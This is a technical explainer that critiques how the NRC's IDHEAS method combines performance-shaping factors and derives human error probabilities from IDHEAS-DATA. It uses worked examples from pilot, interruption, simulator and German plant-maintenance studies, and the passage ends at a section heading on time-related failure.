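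In a study of drivers by Patten and colleagues, the error rate was 0.12 with experienced drivers and low complexity, 0.21 with low experience alone, and 0.25 with high complexity alone. Dividing the last two rates by 0.12 gives weights of 1.75 for low experience and 2.08 for high complexity. When both factors are present, the additive rule predicts a rate of 0.12 × (1 + 0.75 + 1.08) = 0.34, while multiplying the weights gives 0.12 × 1.75 × 2.08 = 0.44. The observed rate was 0.32, much closer to the additive prediction.

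This result supports IDHEAS less than it seems to, because the method adds weights to one another but multiplies the base HEP by their combined effect. Complexity is a base factor, and experience falls under training, which is a weighted factor. An analyst following IDHEAS would therefore multiply the rate for high complexity, 0.25, by the weight for low experience, 1.75, and get 0.44, the prediction that fit the data worse.

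The other experiment tested how well people under acceleration read dials in different light. The error rate was 7 percent in good light. In dim light it was 20 percent at 2G (twice normal gravity) and 45 percent at 4G. Dim light and acceleration together produced roughly double the error rate that either rule predicts. One likely reason is that strong acceleration can reduce the blood supply to the eyes, which impairs vision when dim light already makes it hard to see.

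Dim light is a weighted factor, and acceleration would most naturally be one too, since the environmental attributes already include an unstable or vibrating surface. IDHEAS would therefore combine them by addition, which gives a result that is much too low. Acceleration of 4G is rare in nuclear work, but the same problem could arise wherever two conditions, such as smoke and poor lighting, impair the same ability.

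### The interaction factor

The general formula in IDHEAS-G can correct for such cases. Xing and colleagues multiply the result by an interaction factor, C, which represents any effect of the combination that the sum of the separate effects misses. A value above 1 means the factors make each other worse, and a value below 1 means they partly overlap or offset each other. If both factors in the driver study are treated as weights, C would be 0.32 / 0.34, or about 0.94, while for the dial readings it would be about 2.

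C is 1 by default, which leaves the additive result unchanged. The developers chose this value because the studies they reviewed mostly found that effects add. They expect analysts to use another value only when data support it, but nobody has such data for most combinations of factors. The default is a reasonable starting point, but it is not evidence that a particular pair of factors does not interact.

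The published formula for IDHEAS-ECA, the method analysts use in practice, does not include C, the factor for interactions between conditions. It includes a factor for the chance that people notice and correct an error, but that factor can only lower the probability of error. An analyst who knew that two conditions made each other worse would have no standard place to enter that information.

### What the NRC's review found

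The research that Baweja and colleagues examined generally supports adding the effects of separate factors. Studies of heat and noise, for example, rarely found that the two together did more harm than the sum of their separate effects. In two studies, Mount and colleagues found no sign that ability and conscientiousness interact in their effect on job performance.

This kind of evidence applies only partly to error probabilities, because much of it concerns performance scores. Two conditions might each lower a test score by ten points and together lower it by twenty, while their effects on the rate of rare, serious mistakes multiply. Most of the studies also covered only one or two factors and were not designed to find a general rule.

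All but one of the interviewees, however, believed that the factors depend on one another. The exception, HEART's developer, knew of no consistent evidence that factors do more harm together than the sum of what they do separately, and mentioned cases in which one offsets another, such as noise counteracting lack of sleep. NARA's developer recalled data in which several factors together had a greater effect than their sum. His team looked for a clear pattern in limited data and in sessions with experts but did not find one.

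According to the review, addition suits independent factors and multiplication may suit factors that interact. This confuses whether factors tend to occur together with whether one changes the effect of another. Time pressure and stress often occur together, which matters when an analyst decides whether to count both, but that doesn't show whether stress does more harm when time is short. Multiplication doesn't answer that question either, because it assumes that each factor raises the error rate by the same ratio whatever else is present. Neither rule can represent noise that worsens a rested operator's performance but improves a tired one's.

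Baweja and colleagues recommended experiments that vary three factors at a time, as one interviewee had suggested. Three would be enough to reveal some interactions between factors without making the experiment unmanageable.

They also checked how often the IDHEAS formula gives a probability above 1, which is impossible. For each function, they took the three factors with the largest weights and combined them with a range of base HEPs, producing 3,671 scenarios. The result exceeded 1 in about 2 percent of the scenarios for interteam coordination, 20 percent for detection, 28 percent for action execution, 80 percent for decisionmaking and 86 percent for understanding. The main text of their report gives a range of about 1 to nearly 50 percent, which does not match these figures. The highest result was 48, for understanding.

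The scenarios were extreme by design, so these percentages do not measure how often the problem would arise in practice. They show, however, that the weighted factors can have as strong an effect as the base factors. A base HEP cannot exceed 1, so three weights can produce a result of 48 only if at least one of them is above 16. Multiplying the weights would have given even higher values. The laboratory suggested passing the results through an S-shaped curve that keeps them below 1 and preserves their order.

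## How a study becomes an entry in IDHEAS-DATA

Most of the starting probabilities and weights in IDHEAS-ECA draw on work that was not done for IDHEAS. An analyst has to classify errors as different as a pilot repeating a radio message incorrectly, a pharmacist choosing the wrong package and a control-room crew missing an alarm under the same five cognitive functions and twenty factors before comparing them. Xing and colleagues call this step generalization. The analyst reads a study, decides which cognitive function failed and which harmful conditions were present, and records the error rates under those headings. Turning the records into a probability is a separate step, which they call integration.

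### Five kinds of source

In *Use of IDHEAS to Generalize Human Performance Data*, Xing and Chang (2018) write that the same people would ideally repeat each task thousands of times in every context. The draft of the database instead specifies a variety of people, so that the error rate represents an average operator. Xing and colleagues accept that no such data exist and draw on five kinds of source, each with its own weakness.

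Data from nuclear simulators and plant records come closest to the work the NRC regulates. Sources include SACADA, HuREX (a similar Korean database), and a study of maintenance errors at German plants. These sources count both errors and attempts, so an analyst can calculate an error rate. If they also describe the conditions, that rate can inform a base HEP. But databases define failure differently, and a plant seldom repeats exactly the same conditions.

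Records from other industries can also provide error rates. Pharmacy staff made the wrong choice among ambiguously labeled items 5 percent of the time, made mistakes with values, units or scales 2 percent of the time, and left out a procedural step 0.6 percent of the time. Each figure describes a recognizable kind of error, but the conditions under which the errors occurred may be unclear. An average over good and bad conditions can't serve as the probability for either. Xing and colleagues would use such an average only to check a range of probabilities they had obtained another way.

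Laboratory experiments are better at isolating the effect of a condition, because the experimenter changes it and keeps the rest the same. In a study of people driving and fighting in a military weapon system, interruptions raised the error rate from 4 to 8 percent. In a flight simulator, pilots flying through icing weather stalled the aircraft 18 percent of the time with accurate information, and 89 percent of the time when 30 percent of the information was wrong. However, most experiments vary only one or two conditions, while an accident may combine many.

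Expert judgment can cover situations that nobody has measured. The panel for the 2017 at-power method put the probability of failure at 0.001 when information was not misleading, 0.03 when it was obviously wrong, and 0.08 when it was wrong but not obviously so. Xing and colleagues use such estimates for the middle and the range of plausible values in the context the experts had in mind, but that context often goes unrecorded. The at-power panel assumed that operators would follow procedures and would diagnose a problem correctly if they had the right information. These assumptions may not hold for people working outside a control room.

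According to the panel, misleading information multiplies the chance of failure by 30 to 80, while the icing experiment gives a factor of about 5. These results are closer than they look, because a failure rate that starts at 18 percent can't grow by more than a factor of 5.5 before it reaches 100 percent. Experimenters need tasks on which people fail fairly often, or they would see hardly any errors in a few sessions, but a high starting rate limits the size of the effect they can find.

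The last kind of source is general statistics, rankings and classifications. One example is an estimate that medical errors cause at least 250,000 deaths a year in the United States. Another comes from Dungeness B, a British nuclear power station, where a team replacing a computer system made 22,000 connections with an error rate below 2 percent. Unlike the medical estimate, the Dungeness figure includes the number of attempts, but it doesn't show what kinds of mistakes the team made or whether most of them occurred on a few awkward connections.

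### Why a ranking of causes cannot give a probability

Accident investigators often report the most frequent causes. In airplane maintenance, Virovac and colleagues attributed 16 percent of errors to communication, 12 percent to equipment and tools, 12 percent to the work environment, and 6.5 percent to complexity. In British railway accidents, Kyriakidis and colleagues found safety culture most often, at 19 percent, followed by familiarity at 15 percent and distraction at 13 percent.

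In the maintenance figures, poor communication accounts for more than twice as many errors as complexity, but this doesn't show which is more likely to lead to an error when it is present. Suppose investigators trace 160 errors to communication and 65 to complexity, over a period in which workers handed a job to a colleague 100,000 times and carried out 5,000 complex jobs. The error rate is then 0.0016 per handover and 0.013 per complex job, so complexity is about eight times as likely to lead to an error when it is present. With different numbers of handovers and complex jobs, communication could have the higher rate, and the ranking by number of errors would be the same.

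Investigators rarely have these numbers because they start with failures and don't investigate complex repairs that went well. Xing and colleagues therefore use rankings to decide which context factors are relevant to a type of error, and use other sources to estimate the size of the effect.

### The mapping and the seven columns

Xing and colleagues compare mapping a study to the qualitative part of a human reliability analysis, with the published study taking the place of the accident scenario. The analyst works out what the participants had to do, what counted as an error, and whether they had enough time. The analyst then matches the errors to one or more failure modes, matches the conditions to attributes of the context factors, enters the reported rates, and notes any uncertainty in the study or in the matching.

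The result is one table row, which Xing and colleagues call a datapoint. A row can hold several error rates if the study measured the same task at different levels of one condition. A study that examined two tasks or two conditions can supply several rows. The entry below is their worked example, for a study by Prinzo and colleagues of pilots repeating messages from air traffic controllers.

| Column | What it records | Entry for the pilot study |
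|---|---|---|
| 1 | Attribute of the context factor | Task complexity: number of key messages to keep in mind |
| 2 | Function that failed | Understanding |
| 3 | Error rates | 0.036 for 5 messages, 0.05 for 8, 0.11 for 11, 0.23 for 15, 0.32 for 17, above 0.5 for more than 20 |
| 4 | Task and definition of error | Pilots listen to key messages and read them back |
| 5 | How the study measured the attribute | Number of key messages in one transmission |
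| 6 | Other conditions and uncertainties | Routine and emergency operation mixed, so other factors may be present |
| 7 | Source | Reports by Prinzo and colleagues |

The sixth column also has to record whether people were short of time. If they were, the reported error rate includes failures from running out of time as well as cognitive errors, and IDHEAS calculates the probabilities of those separately.

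### Pilots reading back messages

A controller's transmission may contain several instructions, such as a new heading, an altitude and a radio frequency. The pilot remembers them and repeats them at the end so that the controller can catch a mistake. Prinzo and colleagues analyzed thousands of recorded transmissions and counted an error when a pilot misstated or left out a key element. The pilots had no colleague to check them but were not under time pressure. Their flying experience did not correlate with their error rate.

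The rates rise faster than the length of the message alone would explain. If an error means at least one mistake in a transmission, a rate of 0.036 for five elements implies a chance of about 0.007 per element. The same chance per element would produce a rate of 0.06 for eight elements, close to the observed 0.05. For 15 and 17 elements, it would produce rates of only 0.10 and 0.12, but the observed rates were 0.23 and 0.32. Long transmissions therefore seem to make each element harder to repeat, as one would expect if they overloaded working memory.

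It is less clear which cognitive function failed. Xing and colleagues first describe the pilots' mental activity as perceiving and communicating information, both of which are steps of detection in their own model. They then classify the errors under understanding, reasoning that a pilot has to identify, comprehend and relate all the elements in the transmission.

The detailed list of failure modes does not settle whether a pilot's error is a failure of detection or of understanding. In the version published in *Use of IDHEAS General Methodology to Incorporate Human Performance Data* (Xing and Chang, 2018), the error could be a misperceived cue, information "not retained or incorrectly retained", or miscommunicated information, all of which are failures of detection. It could also be a miscommunicated outcome of understanding. A pilot can repeat an instruction correctly without understanding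 it, or understand it and still say the wrong number, although understanding how instructions fit together probably helps a pilot remember them. The sharp rise in errors for long messages suggests that retention was the main difficulty, which would favor classifying the errors as failures of detection.

The choice of letter in the second column matters because it determines which error probability the study can influence. For detection with seven to eleven competing signals, IDHEAS-ECA uses an error probability of 0.01. The pilots' error rate for eight elements was five times as high. Keeping track of competing signals differs from remembering a list, but an analyst who filed the pilot study under detection instead of understanding would still have had to reconcile the two figures.

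The format allows an analyst to enter more than one function. "Detection and understanding" would have been a defensible entry for the pilots, but someone would later have to divide the error rate between the two functions.

Users of IDHEAS-ECA face a similar choice when they analyze a scenario. According to Chang, an NRC working group applied the method to the agency's plant models, and its main difficulty with the failure modes was deciding whether it could leave out understanding and decisionmaking. If specialists hesitate over an action they can describe in detail, two analysts might well classify the same published experiment differently.

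### Losing one's place after an interruption

The draft uses the pilot study to inform a base HEP, and its second worked example uses an experiment to inform a weight. Altmann and colleagues had people carry out a computerized procedure after memorizing the order of its steps. They interrupted participants for about 3 to 30 seconds and recorded the errors they made when they resumed. A sequence error meant losing one's place in the procedure, and a non-sequence error meant choosing the correct step but doing it incorrectly.

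| Length of interruption | Sequence errors | Non-sequence errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 2% |
| 3 seconds | 4% | 2% |
| 13 seconds | 10% | 2% |
| 22 seconds | 14% | 2% |

People who had been away from the task for 22 seconds were seven times as likely to lose their place (a sequence error), but no worse at performing the step they chose. Xing and colleagues put the study under action execution, base the entry on the sequence errors, and keep the other error data for reference.

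Both kinds of mistake are failures of action execution, one of the five functions. The weight for a 22-second interruption could be 7 if the analyst counts only sequence errors, or 1 if the analyst counts only the others. Counting both gives an error rate of 4 percent without an interruption and 16 percent with one, for a weight of 4. The more detailed failure modes in IDHEAS-G can separate skipped steps from badly performed ones, but IDHEAS-ECA can't, so an analyst has to choose a single weight for interruption even if the task carries mainly one of these risks.

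Xing and colleagues see no major uncertainty in this experiment, and the measurement looks solid. But its participants worked from memory, while control-room operators usually have the written procedure in front of them and can mark their place, which ought to make an interruption less harmful.

Comparing the experiment by Altmann and colleagues with a similar one shows why the database records the effect of most factors as a ratio. In the slides by Xing and Chang, people performing sequences of actions made errors 15 percent of the time without interruptions, 30 percent after an interruption of 2.8 seconds, and 45 percent after one of 4.4 seconds. The error rate without interruptions was more than seven times the 2 percent that Altmann and colleagues found, but in both experiments an interruption of about three seconds doubled the error rate.

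### How simulator training feeds the database

SACADA needs less translation than a published experiment, because the NRC built it on the same cognitive model as IDHEAS-G. For each malfunction in a training scenario, it lists the responses that instructors expect from the crew. Every expected response is an opportunity for error, so the database includes the number of attempts, which accident reports lack.

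In an example from Chang, fourteen crews went through the same scenario, which began when a pump that supplies cooling water to other equipment failed. Thirteen crews recognized that the pump had stopped and one did not. SACADA classified recognizing the failure as detection. It also recorded that the alarm panel had been dark just beforehand, that the operators had to rely on their own awareness to notice the failure because no procedure prompted them, and that no foreseeable factor made the task harder.

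One failure in fourteen attempts is a rate of 0.07, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.002 to 0.34. To narrow the interval, an analyst has to pool this response with others that have the same function and context. SACADA's standard descriptions make pooling possible across scenarios and plants. The descriptions work less well for failures of supervision and communication, which correspond to steps in several functions.

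The context can also look different before and after a failure. The fourteen crews' responses may not be suitable for estimating the lowest HEP, even though no known factor was working against them. The comments on the crew that failed mention a key alarm "not seen due to poor practices" and a lack of questioning attitude, and IDHEAS would treat poor practices as a harmful factor. Some of the thirteen successful crews may have had the same habits and noticed the pump anyway. Unless the instructors noted this too, nobody can calculate how much poor practices raise the error rate. Like an accident investigator's list of causes, comments written only after a failure don't show how often the same factors were present when nothing went wrong.

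The detail in these records can still reveal differences that the context factors don't capture. Chang reports that crews missed signals mostly because they were relying on their own awareness. In the NRC's risk models, however, a procedure usually directs operators to the signal, so an error rate that mixes the two situations could be too high for the actions in those models. The NRC plans to use this finding in more specific guidance.

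IDHEAS-DATA contains only part of the data that SACADA and HuREX have collected. In 2024, according to Chang, the NRC was preparing to add more to the guidance for IDHEAS-ECA, after early comparisons had shown differences between simulator and maintenance data that were too large to ignore.

### The 27 tables and their gaps

The draft sorts its rows into 27 tables, according to the part of the method that each is meant to inform.

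| Tables | What they record | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Error rates under unfamiliar scenarios, poor information and complex tasks | Base HEPs |
| 4–20 | Error rates as attributes of the other 17 factors vary | Weights |
| 21 | Error rates with no known harmful factor present | Lowest HEPs |
| 22 | Error rates with two or more factors, separately and together | Interaction between factors |
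| 23–24 | How long tasks take, and what changes the time | Probability of running out of time |
| 25 | Cases and data in which one action affects another | Dependency |
| 26 | Cases in which people recovered from an error | Credit for recovery |
| 27 | Situations in which a high percentage of people failed | Help in spotting the main causes of failure |

Table 21 is among the harder tables to fill. Each row should come from many attempts and a single type of failure. The people making the attempts should have had enough time, faced none of the 20 harmful factors and checked their work, and no later correction should have hidden any errors. Xing and colleagues say that hardly any source meets all these conditions, so they accept sources that meet most of them and mark what is missing.

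There is also little evidence on coordination between teams. The slides by Xing and Chang summarize what they had found by 2018 on multitasking, distraction and interruption. They had several results for detection, ranging from almost no effect to an error rate about seven times as high, but none for teamwork. They listed one doubling of errors after an interruption separately, without settling which function it belonged to. For understanding they had only one result, from a study of pilots who had to watch for ice and answer air traffic control at the same time. The pilots' rate of wrong diagnoses rose from 1 to 37 percent, a factor of 37.

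This imbalance probably reflects what is easy to study. One person can read dials or follow steps on a screen in a laboratory, and the experimenter can repeat the trial hundreds of times. Observing how a control room and a field team share information takes two teams, a realistic event and much more time per trial.

Xing and colleagues note that everyone in the pilot study, the interruption experiment and the experiment on reading dials under acceleration worked without a colleague to check their work. This condition falls under work processes, the factor that includes checking one's own work and other people's. Because it was present in every trial, it may have raised all the error rates, but the studies can't show by how much. The draft's sample entries for these three studies also don't list the missing check in the sixth column, where someone combining the data would look for it.

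Even when a source compares different amounts of checking, the weight depends on which rates the analyst compares. For failing to restore equipment after maintenance, Xing and Chang list a rate of 0.003 for two people whose work an operator checks, 0.005 for one person with the same check, and 0.05 for one person with no check. Their factor of 1.7 for "no team verification" is the ratio of the second rate to the first. Removing the operator's check as well makes the rate another ten times higher.

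It is also not obvious which table should hold the result. IDHEAS-ECA lists the lack of a peer check as an attribute under both staffing and work processes. Work processes also has a separate attribute for the lack of self-checking or cross-checking. Chang acknowledges that analysts have difficulty telling these three attributes apart.

### Errors in the draft and the 2025 edition

The draft contains data generalized up to 2019. Xing and colleagues advise practitioners to check its unverified entries before using them, although the same data had already gone into the first version of IDHEAS-ECA.

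Some of the published examples contain discrepancies that a check could catch. The draft's account of its sources gives the pilots' error rate as 30 percent for 12 elements, but the sample entry lists 11 percent for 11 elements and 23 percent for 15. Another sample entry gives 7.6 to 11.5 minutes as the time four simulator crews took to switch off the coolant pumps after the reactor shut down. Those times are measured from the start of the scenario, three minutes before the shutdown, so the correct range is 4.6 to 8.5 minutes.

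An example in the 2018 slides reverses the direction of an effect. In an experiment on detecting targets, interruptions raised accuracy on a simple task from 0.726 to 0.803 and lowered it on a complex one from 0.549 to 0.441. Xing and Chang give factors of 1.1 for the simple task and 0.9 for the complex one, which would mean interruptions caused slightly more errors on the simple task and slightly fewer on the complex one. They appear to have compared accuracies, but their definition requires error rates, which give factors of about 0.7 and 1.2. The slides describe the work as preliminary, and the differences are small compared with the larger effects in the database, but a user who saw only the factors would have no reason to suspect a mistake.

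The NRC asked Pacific Northwest National Laboratory to check whether the draft used the literature correctly. Slides by Chang and colleagues from November 2021 list that review as complete. The 2025 edition changed "Human Reliability Data" in the title to "Human Reliability Database". NRC's *Research Information Letters* (2025) lists titles and dates for that edition and the later verification report but doesn't summarize corrections, so a rate from the draft may differ from the one in the current database.

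## From mapped studies to usable probabilities

An analyst using IDHEAS-ECA needs one number for each lowest HEP, base HEP and weight. A row in IDHEAS-DATA rarely gives that number directly, because most studies measured several effects at once. Integration therefore separates those effects before combining the data. The draft by Xing and colleagues describes how they did this in 2019 for the first version of IDHEAS-ECA. The error rates below come from that draft and are unverified.

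A single-component entry gives the error rate for one function under one attribute and can be used directly in an estimate. A multi-component entry mixes several functions or attributes. For example, operators watching for collisions in simulated ship control made detection errors 11 percent of the time in emergencies, but they were also doing a second task and had little time. A bounding entry covers a whole event whose effects can't be separated, such as a flight that ended in an accident. Xing and colleagues use bounding entries only to check or limit an estimate.

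Xing and colleagues start with the lowest HEPs, because the later steps depend on them. They use these to separate the mixed error rates for the three base factors, which gives them the base HEPs. They then use the base HEPs to separate the mixed rates behind the weights. They compare the results with benchmarks, put the new averages back into the separation step, and repeat. They have no numerical test for when to stop, only the aim of making the averages represent the breadth of the data.

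### The lowest HEP for detection

In the draft, Xing and colleagues work through one parameter in full, the lowest HEP for detection. They start from twelve error rates. Few of these came from ideal conditions, so they correct them with rough factors. They divide a rate by 5 if either self-checking or checking by a colleague was missing, and by 10 if both were. They divide by 5 to 10 to correct for complexity. They multiply by 2 to 10 if people could correct their errors before anyone counted them. The table shows six of the twelve rates.

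| Task | Reported error rate | Correction | Corrected error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing alarms in simulator training | 0.0021 (4 in 1,872) | Divide by 5 to 10 for other possible factors | 0.0002 to 0.0004 |
| Checking indicators in simulator training | 0.0034 (3 in 870) | Divide by 5 to 10 for other possible factors | 0.0003 to 0.0007 |
| Reading meters in the military | 0.0005 | Divide by 5 for no colleague's check | 0.0001 |
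| Reading a gauge | 0.005 | Divide by 7 for a missing check and a possibly poor display | 0.0007 |
| Watching for collisions in routine ship control | 0.009 | Divide by 5 to 10 for complexity, and again for a second task | 0.00009 to 0.00036 |
| Simplest possible tasks (engineering judgment) | 0.0001 | None | 0.0001 |

The reported rates in the table differ by a factor of 90, and the corrected ones by a factor of about 8. Xing and colleagues take the agreement between different kinds of sources as a sign that the data converge. But the correction factors come from early estimates of the same base HEPs and weights that the procedure is meant to produce, and the choice between 5 and 10 leaves room to bring the rates closer together.

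The draft sets the lowest HEP at 0.0001, near the bottom of the range of corrected rates, on the grounds that the lower end suits a "lowest" probability better than the average does. This argument is weak because each corrected rate is already an estimate of the error probability with no harmful factor present. Choosing the bottom would make sense if the corrections had left some harmful factors in, which is possible but would need evidence. The draft gives the average as 0.00018, but the midpoints of its own corrected rates average about 0.00028. Compared with that average, choosing 0.0001 lowers the starting probability for every easy detection task by a factor of nearly three.

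The worked example contains other slips. For errors in using a text editor, the draft gives 0.005 divided by 10 as 0.0002 instead of 0.0005. It also counts two figures as results of controlled experiments but labels both "engineering judgment" elsewhere.

Xing and colleagues then check the result against expert judgment and whole-event data. The two expert figures, 0.0001 and 0.0002, were already among the twelve rates, so they are not an independent test. The whole-event data include 800 errors by air traffic controllers in 40 million operations, a rate of 0.00002. Controllers had good chances to recover from mistakes, so Xing and colleagues multiply this rate by 5 to 10. They report a range of 0.0002 to 0.0004, but the multiplication gives 0.0001 to 0.0002.

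They consider 0.0001 a reasonable lowest HEP for a single function because the whole-event error rates, after such corrections, are higher. A whole event usually offers several chances to fail, so its error rate should exceed that lowest HEP. But this comparison can only detect an estimate that is too high, so a lowest HEP of 0.00001 would also have passed.

### What the German maintenance data can support

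The draft gives a lowest HEP of 0.0001 for action execution without showing how it was derived. Its sample entries come from Preischl and Hellmich, who took human errors from reportable events at German nuclear plants and worked out how often staff had performed the same tasks. Xing and colleagues selected tasks that staff had performed more than a thousand times with no prominent harmful factor.

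| Error | Errors and attempts | Error rate | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the wrong control on a panel | 7 in 8,058 | 0.00087 | 0.0003 to 0.0018 |
| Skipping a step in a frequent sequence | 3 in 3,067 | 0.00098 | 0.0002 to 0.0029 |
| Misremembering professional knowledge | 2 in 2,088 | 0.00096 | 0.0001 to 0.0035 |
| Forgetting to operate a local valve | 1 in 1,470 | 0.00068 | 0.00002 to 0.0038 |
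| Forgetting to operate a control in the main control room | 1 in 1,347 | 0.00074 | 0.00002 to 0.0041 |

The draft defines an error rate as errors divided by attempts, but its printed rates are slightly higher than that ratio, including the 0.0008 given for the valve. All five printed rates match the median of a Bayesian estimate that starts from the Jeffreys prior. This is a sensible way to treat small counts, but it is not the rate the draft defines.

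The five tasks together had 14 errors in 16,030 attempts, a rate of about 0.0009 with a 95 percent interval of 0.0005 to 0.0015. This pooled rate is almost nine times the lowest HEP of 0.0001, which lies well below the interval, so the German data can support that HEP only after a correction. If no colleague checked the work, dividing the pooled rate by 5, as in the detection example, would give 0.00017, and dividing it by 10 would give 0.00009. Other entries may also have influenced the choice of the lowest HEP, since the draft mentions error rates as low as 0.0001 for simple, frequent tasks.

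The size of the correction depends on conditions that the German data don't specify. Xing and colleagues record that staff had enough time and checked their own work, but they don't know whether a coworker checked it too. If no coworker did, the rate would be too high for a lowest HEP. They also don't know whether staff corrected some mistakes before these could cause a reportable event. If so, the count would omit those mistakes and the rate would be too low.

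Two of the tasks were not free of harmful factors either. The panel had similar controls within reach of each other, and the control-room task had badly placed indicator lamps. Both are problems with the human-system interface, one of the 20 factors. Drawing the sample from event reports may add a further bias by leaving out the most reliable tasks, since a task that nobody ever got wrong would not have led to a report.

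The counts also refer to steps, not whole tasks. Xing and colleagues note that per-step rates could be higher than whole-task rates if some tasks contained several errors. More often, per-step rates would be lower. If a task has five steps, each with an error probability of 0.0009, the probability of at least one error is about 0.0045.

The other lowest HEPs have less support. For understanding, the draft reports error rates between 0.001 and 0.01 and sets the lowest HEP at 0.001, because diagnosis is usually somewhat complex and the effect of that complexity has to be removed. For decisionmaking, it has only a few entries, including SACADA rates around 0.01, and again sets the value at 0.001. Interteam coordination also receives 0.001, but the draft's summary of the lowest-HEP table mentions no error rates for it.

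### Dividing a mixed error rate

Once they have the lowest HEPs, Xing and colleagues can estimate how much of an error rate is due to lack of time. Suppose people diagnosing a fault under time pressure fail 5.1 percent of the time with good information and 15 percent of the time with poor information. With good information, the probability of cognitive error should be the lowest HEP for understanding, 0.1 percent, so the remaining 5 percent counts as failure from lack of time. Subtracting that 5 percent from the 15 percent leaves a 10 percent probability of cognitive error with poor information.

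Subtraction is slightly inexact because a person can fail in both ways at once. The exact figure is 0.105. Poor information may also slow people down, which is a larger source of uncertainty. If it does, lack of time accounts for more than 0.05 of the second rate. Xing and colleagues adjust for this when a source shows that the time available differed between the two conditions.

A study may report one error rate for a task that needs both understanding and decisionmaking. Unless the source suggests otherwise, Xing and colleagues assign half the rate to each function. SACADA records the two functions separately, so its data can be used to test this rule. In scenarios classed as anomalies, operators performed unsatisfactorily in 8 of 69 diagnosis tasks, a rate of 0.116, and in 1 of 92 decisionmaking tasks, a rate of 0.011.

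If a task required both and the two could fail independently, the probability of failing at least one would be

1 − (1 − 0.116) × (1 − 0.011) ≈ 0.126

An analyst who knew only this combined rate would assign 0.063 to each function. That is a little over half the observed rate for diagnosis and almost six times the rate for decisionmaking.

The counts are small, so the size of this mistake is uncertain. The 95 percent interval for the error rate runs from 0.05 to 0.22 for diagnosis and from 0.0003 to 0.06 for decisionmaking. The true decisionmaking rate could therefore be about forty times lower or five times higher than the observed rate of one error in 92 attempts. The evidence that the two rates differ is stronger. If they were the same, a result this uneven would occur about once in 200 times (by Fisher's exact test). But that calculation treats every task as independent, and tasks performed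 by the same crew may not be. Other harmful factors may also have been present in either set.

The equal split does little harm when a task needs both functions, because the two halves add up to roughly the right total. But if an analyst decides that a task needs only one function, such as diagnosis without a real decision, the task receives about half the error probability it should have. Such cases are likely to arise, because NRC analysts found it hard to judge when they could leave out either function.

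The lowest HEPs are 0.001 for both functions, so no one could have used them to tell that the rates were uneven. A better rule would divide a mixed rate in proportion to single-component estimates for the same attribute, where these exist. This would also fit the procedure, which is supposed to use the first estimates to guide the separation.

### Estimating base HEPs and weights

To set a base HEP, Xing and colleagues prefer to start with single-component data from nuclear plants and simulators, then use other sources to adjust the value within its uncertainty. Without nuclear data, they start with the average of the data they have. If they have only a few mixed entries, they work out a range and take the middle.

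In the detection example, Xing and colleagues divided the ship study's routine error rate by 5 to 10 to remove the effect of the second task. Applying the same adjustment to the study's emergency rate of 0.106 would give a range of about 0.011 to 0.021, with a midpoint of 0.016. The result would still include the effect of time pressure, and another analyst could reasonably choose a different divisor.

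Unfamiliar tasks have better coverage because Preischl and Hellmich recorded how often staff performed each task. In the draft, error rates for action execution rise from 0.0001 for simple, frequent tasks to 0.33 for extremely rare ones. The upper figure is close to the base HEP of 0.35 that IDHEAS-ECA assigns to action execution in an extremely rare scenario with no plan, although the draft does not show that one was derived from the other. The error rates for rare tasks also rest on few attempts. The German data include one error in seven transports of fuel assemblies, which gives a 95 percent interval of 0.004 to 0.58.

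A weight is the ratio of two error rates from the same study, but a condition that affected both rates does not cancel out, because IDHEAS adds the effects of several factors rather than multiplying them. Suppose that having no colleague to check the work makes errors five times as likely, the factor Xing and colleagues use for detection. Suppose also that nobody checked the participants' work in an experiment, and that an interruption doubled their error rate. If *b* is the error probability when work is checked and uninterrupted, participants made errors at a rate of 5*b* without the interruption and 10*b* with it.

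Under the additive rule, the missing check adds 4*b* to the base rate of *b*, so the interruption must add another 5*b* to reach 10*b*, which gives it a weight of 6. An analyst who divides the two observed rates gets a weight of 2, and with that value the formula predicts an error rate of 6*b* for the participants instead of the observed 10*b*. The difference matters because no colleague checked the participants in several of the experiments in the draft, including the one on interruptions. Xing and colleagues say that they separated mixed entries before deriving weights, but they do not work through an example, so it is unclear whether they made this correction.

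The draft has no error rates for many attributes of work processes and teamwork. It gives these attributes placeholder weights of 1.1 or 1.2, which Xing and colleagues intend to replace as data become available. Until then, the method treats a poorly studied problem as almost harmless, since even ten attributes with a weight of 1.1 would only double the base HEP. By comparison, the draft's correction for a missing check, which also belongs to work processes, is a factor of 5.

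### Judgment, benchmarks and uncertainty

NRC staff integrated the data by hand. They considered fitting all the parameters at once with statistical software, but they had too little data for so many unknowns, and the results would have depended heavily on the starting values. Instead, they chose among averaging, interpolation, reasoning and engineering judgment case by case. Separating the mixed entries often meant reading more papers by the same researchers to find out what participants had done. Another team could follow the same procedure and arrive at different values.

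Finally, Xing and colleagues compared the results with studies that rank types of error and contributing factors, with reported rates of human events, and with error probabilities from an expert panel that the NRC convened in 2018. The panel had considered FLEX, the strategies (including portable equipment) that plants use to cope with severe events. Xing and colleagues adjusted some base HEPs and weights toward these benchmarks, within the uncertainty of the data, but do not list which ones. Agreement between IDHEAS-ECA and the 2018 panel is therefore not independent evidence that the method is accurate.

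Radziszewski and Sakurahara (2026), in *Quantifying and Reducing HRA Uncertainty in Advanced Reactors*, propose a Bayesian alternative to manual integration. Each parameter starts with a wide range of equally likely values. Counts of errors and attempts then narrow that range, and a parameter with no data keeps the range it started with. The analyst can then see which missing data contribute most to the uncertainty in an HEP. They also note that the IDHEAS-ECA guidance addresses uncertainty mainly in the time calculation and much less in the probability of cognitive error.

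A test of the approach used a simplified model with two base factors and two weighted factors, and 21 rows of synthetic data that resembled IDHEAS-DATA in structure. In three example cases, the 95th percentile of the human error probability was 1.9 to 3.6 times the 5th percentile. The ratio can reach an estimated 5 to 10 when an important state of a factor has fewer than three entries.

The uncertainty in the full method could be larger. Radziszewski and Sakurahara assumed that no weight exceeds 5, but IDHEAS-ECA has weights as high as 20. Their model also assumes that all studies of a given condition measure the same underlying error rate, although real studies use different people, tasks and definitions of error. They are now applying the approach to the full method and the actual database.

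The data are also changing. The NRC asked Idaho National Laboratory to revisit earlier studies of fully digital control rooms so it could update the calculation in IDHEAS-ECA.

The NRC's public record of its July 2025 verification report gives only a title and release date, so it does not show how the NRC checked the entries or whether it corrected the slips in the worked example.

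## Calculating the probability of running out of time

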